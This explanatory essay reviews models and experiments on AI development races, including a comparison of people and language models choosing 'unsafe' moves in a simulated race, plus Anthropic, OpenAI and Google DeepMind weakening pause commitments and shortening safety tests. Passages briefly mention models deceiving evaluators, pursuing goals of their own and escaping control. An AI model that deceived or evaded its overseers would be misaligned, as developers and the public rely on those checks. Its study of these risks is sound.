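At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why two firms might fail to stop even when both want to.

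This earlier paper uses a starker model, in which each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and keeps the profits from whatever it has built. Only development creates danger, and either firm's work threatens both, so the danger ends only once both have stopped.

A firm keeps developing AI as long as this raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard rate. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then want to stop too.

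Firms can run a large risk of disaster before they reach this stopping point. Suppose development raises a firm's profits by 10% a month, while the hazard starts at 1% a month and doubles every six months. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 10%, after about 20 months. By then, there is about a 54% chance that disaster has already struck. A monopolist with the same profits would stop at the same point, so the risk in this example is so high because the firms consider only profit, not because they are rivals. Where profits depend more on being ahead, competing firms can push the frontier further than a monopolist would.

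Delay in noticing a stop adds a different problem. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and it remains in danger until the rival notices. In the paper's main example, reading its unit of time as a year, the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's lowers them at 25%, and firms discount the future at 10%. Stopping first is then better than racing forever if the average delay is shorter than

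(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*) = 15 years.

This is surprisingly long, because with an average delay of 15 years the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before disaster. The delay is tolerable because racing forever makes disaster certain, while a firm that survives keeps its profits indefinitely. At a lower hazard of 0.6 a year, the longest tolerable delay is seven years.

If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever is one possible equilibrium, although the firms may also stop. If it travels faster, they always stop eventually in this example, but they may still go too far because each wants the other to stop first. With fast detection, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

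### Low, middle and high trust

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may never stop, whatever it sees. Trust here means the perceived chance that the rival is willing to stop at all. With the same values and an average delay of two years, there are three cases.

If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops is too likely to stop alone. Between about 9% and 17%, willing firms may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms can still fail to stop, but the chance of that falls quickly as trust rises, and is at most about 4% when trust is at 50%.

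These trust levels are low because the assumed hazard is so high that a developer loses little by stopping alone. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the middle case disappears, and developers race in every equilibrium unless trust exceeds about 38%.

Faster detection does not always help. Suppose trust is about 8%. If the average detection delay is longer than 2.3 years, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. If it is between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop, and it loses less by waiting when news arrives sooner. Below seven months, a firm can stop first without losing too much. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would destroy the agreement, while one that cut it to six months would make restraint possible again.

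### Why openness helps here but hurt in 2013

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that observing a rival usually makes restraint easier. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge.

In the 2013 model, a team learns how capable its rival is before making its one choice. It can use that knowledge only to work out how much precaution it must give up to win. It cannot reward a careful rival, because the race is over by the time it sees the rival's choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped while it can still stop too, so one firm's caution can lead the other to be cautious.

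So it may be safer for companies to disclose whether they are training a larger model than how well their newest one performs. But it will be hard to disclose one without the other. An evaluator who confirms that a company has slowed down will probably also learn how far it has got, and in a close race that could encourage a rival to speed up.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The finance scholar David Tan, who first published the model in December 2025, considers two players who are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI works as intended and is worth *V* to the winner, while the loser gets nothing. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

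leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The harm from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster. But deployment is worth its risk only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, because players there deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

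Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 80% and *D* is 100. A player will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment makes sense only above 37.5. At a value of 30, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each tries to lead, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Doubling *D* to 200 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 62.5, so a worse disaster only widens the suicide region between them.

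These results depend on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy immediately, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back cannot make anyone safer. He defends this by treating the race as already under way and the opponent's acceleration as the default. If the rival might instead wait, the choice at a value of 30 is between −6 and something close to 0, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan makes this point about nuclear deterrence, where the side that holds back can expect to survive. His model shows how destructive it is to believe that a rival will never wait, but it gives no evidence that AI developers would never wait.

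Tan also thinks that verification can make deployment either safer or more dangerous. A leader that can confirm its rival is years behind has time to test its system properly, but a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He proposes making losing less bad by giving the loser a share of AGI's value. With the numbers above and a *D* of 100, that share must be 40% for AGI to be worth deploying for both players together. If they split the value equally, neither gains by being first.

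### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Governments face a similar choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, though luck also affects who wins. The researchers assume a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a pausing state has none. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*.

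If the states are level, the loser gets nothing and luck matters little, the outcome depends on *C* as follows:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 times | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| Above 8.9 times | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A catastrophe harms both states equally, as in Tan's model, but the harm no longer cancels out, because a state that pauses can win safely and so make a catastrophe less likely. If the loser's payoff is 30% of the winner's, the two cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall when luck matters more, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

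When one state has a large lead, the danger can come from the state behind it. A leader that is ahead by twice as much as a state can gain by racing will pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from about 5% to 18% by racing, which is worth the risk unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good.

If leaders regarded human extinction as even ten times as bad as victory is good, two evenly matched states would both pause. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is rising. They cite open letters, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. This is weak evidence about *C*, because public worry and a signed declaration don't measure how much power a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two of the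 authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Readers can check the calculation, but the claim that the world is moving towards the bottom row of the table needs better support.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

All four models have two players, while the United States alone has four big developers. Fudenberg and Koh can extend their result to any number of firms if each firm immediately sees when another stops. But trusting that every rival will follow is harder when there are more of them. If a company thinks that each rival is 90% likely to follow it, and that they decide independently, the chance that all of them will is 73% with three rivals and 48% with seven. Gan's finding that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows also suggests that more competitors make slowing down harder.

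Still, few people would have to agree. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose, noting that four of the people in the race describe AI as a huge and imminent danger. According to an article in Lawfare, no lab has paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. If that is the only obstacle, the developers are in a middle region, where a credible promise could change the outcome. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too. Where racing is the only equilibrium, promises are useless because every firm would gain by breaking them.

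Nobody can tell which region the developers are in, because nobody knows the hazard rate. In the first table, developers always race if the rate is 1% a month but may hold back if it is 3%. The safety threshold is just as hard to locate, and the model assumes it rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. But if safety researchers need more capable models to learn from, as Amodei and Bostrom believe, a pause could also slow the threshold's rise.

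The assumption that firms lose only their profits makes the models too pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they cared about wider losses. If a company's leaders considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing all its future profits, the lower cutoff in the first table would fall from 2% to 0.2% a month, or from 21% to about 2.4% a year. Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable, since most people who run AI companies presumably don't want to die.

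*Racing to Ruin* is too optimistic in assuming that danger ends when development stops. A model that criminals have already copied stays dangerous. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then stop if *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*) exceeds their profit growth, where *λ* is the hazard, *λ*′ is the speed at which it is rising and *r* is the discount rate. Suppose profits grow by 10% a month, the discount rate is 1% a month and the hazard rises by half a percentage point a month. At a hazard of 1% a month, the formula gives 25%, so the firms stop. At 9% it gives 5%, so they carry on. Fudenberg and Koh describe these firms as having "nothing left to lose". A pause is worth much more if people use it to make existing systems safer, as the rising threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows.

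The models also represent each company or state as one rational person. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years and may put winning the next one ahead of the country's long-term interest. Likewise, a company head who wants to slow down has to persuade investors who may not want to.

### What leaders believe

The models mostly assume that everyone agrees on the danger, but many prominent people don't. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, sets out some of their reasons. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that many good AI systems could counter a rogue one, so people could recover from a disaster. The investor Marc Andreessen objects that arguments that AI poses an existential risk offer no testable hypotheses.

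One sceptic can be enough to start a race. Suppose two companies are level at the safety threshold in the first model, and the true hazard above it is 3% a month. One company's head knows this, but the other's believes the hazard is 0.5%. The sceptic races because 0.5% is below the lower cutoff of 2%. The head who knows the true hazard then races too, because slowing down when a rival won't is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5%. Even at a hazard of 6%, that company could reduce the danger by slowing down only if it were ahead, since slowing down from behind does not move the frontier.

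The sceptic in this example is rational, but to its rival it looks just like a firm that never stops. Unlike that firm, it might change its mind in response to evidence. Tan predicts that even a serious but survivable disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster could slow it. If an accident persuaded both companies that the hazard was 3% instead of 1%, they would no longer have to race and could pace themselves.

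Believing in the danger does not guarantee restraint either. Tan shows that a player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, the "saviour premium". This premium is *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. With a *D* of 100 and chances of 80% and 70%, it is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment in the earlier example. Such a player would deploy an AI worth nothing to it to keep the rival from going first, and would be keener to do so the more it feared a disaster. If the player is right about the rival, deploying first may even be the safer choice. But two companies can easily each believe that their own safety work is better, and at most one of them is right.

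## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

Formal models show what a rational developer would do, but real company heads may reason quite differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put paid volunteers into a small artificial race and recorded every move. The data did not support either of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Their more interesting results are weaker evidence because they come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards.

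### A race between paid volunteers

Each participant played a company competing against one stranger for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

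Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose safe development, each got 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each got 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development therefore earned more points in any single round, whatever the rival did.

Unsafe moves carried a risk at the end of the race, when the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Players who tied each faced a risk based on their own moves, while a loser faced none. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

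Over nine rounds, the average length, players who never changed their approach could expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If players can choose only between these two approaches, the unsafe one is better at 10% whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival is better, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

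Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90%. Before the race, each participant had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how they raced, although the researchers had expected people's general taste for risk to matter.

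The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group played unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for participants' characteristics. The groups also played on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so some of the gap may reflect who took part.

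### What seemed to move the players

The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. It uses logistic regression, in which a positive coefficient means that a factor is associated with more unsafe play. The last column below shows how each coefficient in the fullest version of the regression would change a 50% chance of playing unsafe.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | New chance of playing unsafe |
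|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 65% |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | 43% |
| Player's first move was unsafe | 0.217 (*p* < 0.1) | 55% |

The rival's last move has the best support of the three, since it is significant in every version of this regression that includes it. But the researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, and in that analysis the coefficient is only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). This may be too strict a test, because two strangers who respond to each other's moves for several rounds will end up with similar levels of unsafe play, and the baseline can absorb part of that influence. The influence may also be weaker than the main regressions suggest.

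The finding about position is less reliable, although the paper takes its title from it. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played safe. If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant. After a player's own unsafe move, the sign changes, so players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though that is a reasonable hypothesis for the next one to test.

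First moves predicted later ones more clearly in a simpler regression, with a coefficient of 0.291 (*p* < 0.05). An unsafe first move might influence the rest of the race, or it might just reflect the kind of player who made it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these associations as the effect of one move on the next. Even the fullest regression leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

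To interpret the patterns, they then built a model with four strategies:

- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change.
- *Conditionally Safe* opens with a safe move and then copies the rival's previous move.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* opens with an unsafe move and then copies in the same way.

In a simulated population, players tend to switch to strategies that earn more and occasionally try one at random. When earnings strongly guide these switches, Always Unsafe becomes most common at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does badly throughout, because a rival can play unsafe once, play safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, a rival who does this faces only a 6.7% risk of a setback.

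This version of the model predicts almost no unsafe play at 90%, but people chose it more than half the time. The model matches them better after the researchers add a lot of noise. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing two strategies picks one that earns 10 points more only 52.5% of the time. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing how people played, so the model describes this data but was not tested by it.

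### From a £2 prize to an AI company

The overall rate of unsafe play, 58%, can't be used to estimate how often companies would neglect safety. Fernández Domingos and Han designed the game to reward unsafe moves, and different payoffs would have produced a different rate. The stakes were also tiny. Someone who doesn't mind losing £2 may be far more careful when a company is at stake, or may feel far more pressure to win.

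The game also lacked the hazard externality that tempts real developers to take risks, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Losing was perfectly safe in the game, and at a maximum risk of 90%, Conditionally Safe does well against unsafe rivals because it stays half a step behind. Real developers have less reason to hang back, because coming second wouldn't protect them from a global catastrophe.

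In other ways, real companies are better placed to cooperate than the players, who could not talk, sign an agreement or ask an inspector to check on their rival. These strangers still chose the safe move about 42% of the time, even though unsafe play was rewarded in every round. They also seem to have answered safe moves with safe moves, as people often do in other repeated games. This modestly supports the theoretical prediction that one developer's restraint can encourage another's, and it counts against the idea that rivals will always cut corners when they can.

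### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared 340 people with seven language models in the same game. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. Before every move it received a description of the race so far, and separate software kept the score.

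Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the Gemini models. Responses to risk also differed. The figures below cover whole races, except that those for people leave out the first round.

| Share of unsafe moves | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
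| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Opus 5 was the most extreme, playing unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. That is close to the best policy for a model playing its own copy, because in the payoff table two unsafe players score slightly more than two safe ones at 10% and much less at 90%. By this standard Opus 5 played better than most people, though its choices do not show whether it had worked out that this policy was close to the best.

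People varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar races, and it found eleven patterns. People's races appeared in all eleven, while every race by Opus 5 fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model can also match people's average while choosing differently. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but the rival's previous move was of little use for predicting what it would do next, even though that was the best predictor for people.

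Instructions strongly affected how the models played. In a separate test, researchers described the company's executive to the models on a six-step scale from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The two results aren't quite comparable, because a description in a prompt is closer to an order than to a personality trait.

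The team also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. More capable models would presumably do better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model understood the game.

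Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Gan's model would suggest a steady rise with more competitors, but neither AI model showed one. This is a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs in each round changed with the number of companies and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

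GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), which fits the idea that falling behind makes companies reckless. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because unsafe moves are faster, so the companies that make more of them tend to end up in front.

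### If companies ask AI for advice

These results would matter if company heads started asking AI models how fast to develop AI. Two companies in the same position could get opposite advice because one consulted Gemini and the other GPT-5-nano. An executive who described the company as bold might get a bolder plan than the facts justified and mistake it for an independent opinion.

If all the rivals consulted the same model, their choices would vary less than people's do. A model that favoured speed would push every company to go faster, leaving no cautious competitor to set an example. But if the model was cautious, this uniformity could help, because a company that knew its rival was following the same advice would have less reason to fear being overtaken.

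This goes beyond the experiment, in which the models chose moves in a game and did not advise anyone. A model that knew it was advising a real company about a dangerous product might answer differently, and people could ignore its advice.

### Role-playing the race

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they let players negotiate, spy, regulate and make threats. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic version, two teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research effort. A facilitator then works out what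 happens.

Races kept making the simulated world less stable, and companies' interests kept clashing with those of their governments. Teams regularly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The facilitators strongly influenced these findings. They decided the outcome of open-ended actions, and the evidence consists of three senior facilitators' answers to an expert's questions about the games. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped to develop the game, which is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and starts from conditions that resemble a race. Such a game was likely to produce dangerous races, so the fact that it did is only weak evidence that real ones would occur. The agreements are more informative because teams reached them in a setting designed around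 competition, although a treaty is much easier to sign when no one's job or savings depend on it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised the US president on a crisis. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for government support.

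Participants' recommendations depended on what they already believed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Many also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage was real.

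The participants faced the same rival and the same news, yet they did not all want to race, which matters for the argument that rivalry forces developers to rush. RAND has run hundreds of such exercises, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*. But in the games Predd and colleagues describe, all the participants played the American side and China's programme was scripted, so the games could not show how Beijing would have answered an offer to slow down.

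## What AI companies have done under competition

The heads of AI companies face a choice similar to the one volunteers faced in the race experiment, but with billions of dollars at stake instead of £2. Their safety policies, testing schedules and release dates give some evidence of how they choose, but it is hard to interpret because companies decide what to publish and several causes usually act at once. Anthropic is the most useful case because it made an unusually clear promise in 2023, withdrew it in 2026 and gave competition as a reason.

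### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with stronger safeguards. Under the plan, Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. Anthropic was the first company with such a plan, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

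The promise always had an exception for competition, and Anthropic later broadened it. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024 until the promise ended 16 months later, Anthropic could also have loosened them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make the case to the US government for regulation.

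Anthropic also narrowed one safeguard just before relying on it. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it first applied the standard later that month. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the plausible reason that the main danger at that level was many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees who stole the model would add little to it. But a company under pressure to release a model would also find this reason convenient, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason or the pressure mattered more.

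On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept all its existing safeguards, but stronger protection against theft by hostile states, which it had planned to require of itself, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's reasons

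Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would, in its view, fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

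The strongest part of Anthropic's argument is that one company cannot make the world safe. Its claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is weaker. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers lowers the risk, though the model leaves out any influence that developer loses by falling behind. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can also use the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause.

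Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement (2026) blamed slow government action and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. To illustrate how hard the later safeguards would be, Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls SL5, the report's highest security standard, "currently not possible". This is a poor defence of the change to Anthropic's security plans, because Williams and Freund say the standard it moved to the recommendations was SL4, which is less demanding.

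The timing supports two interpretations. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. A critic can say that Anthropic changed the rule just as it was about to apply. Anthropic also says that it changed its policy as a whole before reaching the higher levels, but it describes this as choosing to restructure the policy openly instead of weakening the safeguards until they were easy to meet.

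### The promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct affects what Anthropic will do. In it, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
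| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two promises apply when the pressure to race is weakest, because Anthropic is far ahead or its rivals are careful. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

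Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point has also changed. Under its old policy, it started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless, but it now starts with looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The two copying strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment differ in a similar way. Two players who open with a safe move and then copy each other play safe for the whole race, while two who open with an unsafe move play unsafe throughout. If every developer waited for evidence that its rivals were being careful before becoming more careful itself, none would find any.

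Anthropic has since added that the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in those cases. Anthropic (2026) says this addition, first made in April, clarifies a freedom it already had. This is a much weaker commitment than a requirement to pause. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

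These promises may soon matter. Version 3.4 treats a doubling of progress due to automation as a sign of a highly capable model, and METR's assessment, published in November, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This finding does not show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the two measures use different baselines and version 3.4 also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

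Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes it harder for the company to use competition as an unstated excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. When that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic may leave sensitive parts out of the published explanation.

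### How analysts and critics judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have required a sacrifice, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would get the same attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without matching Anthropic's new disclosures.

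But they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports instead, which also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still largely grades its own work and could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They add that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of that, in Amodei's essays of September and November.

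Others were less forgiving. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, understood the original policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought the policy inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots. Someone who shares her view loses little from the change, but people who took the promise literally lose more and have good reason to discount the next voluntary promise from any developer.

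### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed and judging that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

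Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers used them. Its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether the others did.

This reasoning suits some dangers better than others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so once a rival has released one, guarding an equally capable second model prevents little harm, except perhaps by buying time if the first is withdrawn. With loss of control, each poorly controlled system adds a new danger, however many others exist. A clause that let a company relax its protection against misuse after a rival's release could therefore be sensible, but applying the same clause to tests for deception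 would increase the danger. None of the three companies' clauses, as they describe them, clearly distinguishes between these two kinds of danger.

The clauses also show that the leading developers had come to hold similar positions. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs in early 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy a year later. They may have imitated one another or responded to the same pressure.

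### Time for safety tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that people close to the company blamed competitive pressure. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests. One said that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3, a much more capable reasoning model, had less than a week. One person who tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

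OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that it had relatively little time and might have found more with longer access. METR's account independently supports the claim that time was short, but it does not explain why.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and that staff were invited to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that rivalry influenced the date. But a company might also stick to an announced date to avoid embarrassment.

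This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of competition very well. Between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI automated many tests, began releasing models more often and gained experience with earlier ones, all of which could shorten testing even without competition. The accounts also come from unnamed people, who may have been unusually worried. A better test would compare similar releases by the same company, some just before a rival's launch and others in months without one. If testing were consistently shorter before a rival's launch, competition would be the most likely cause.

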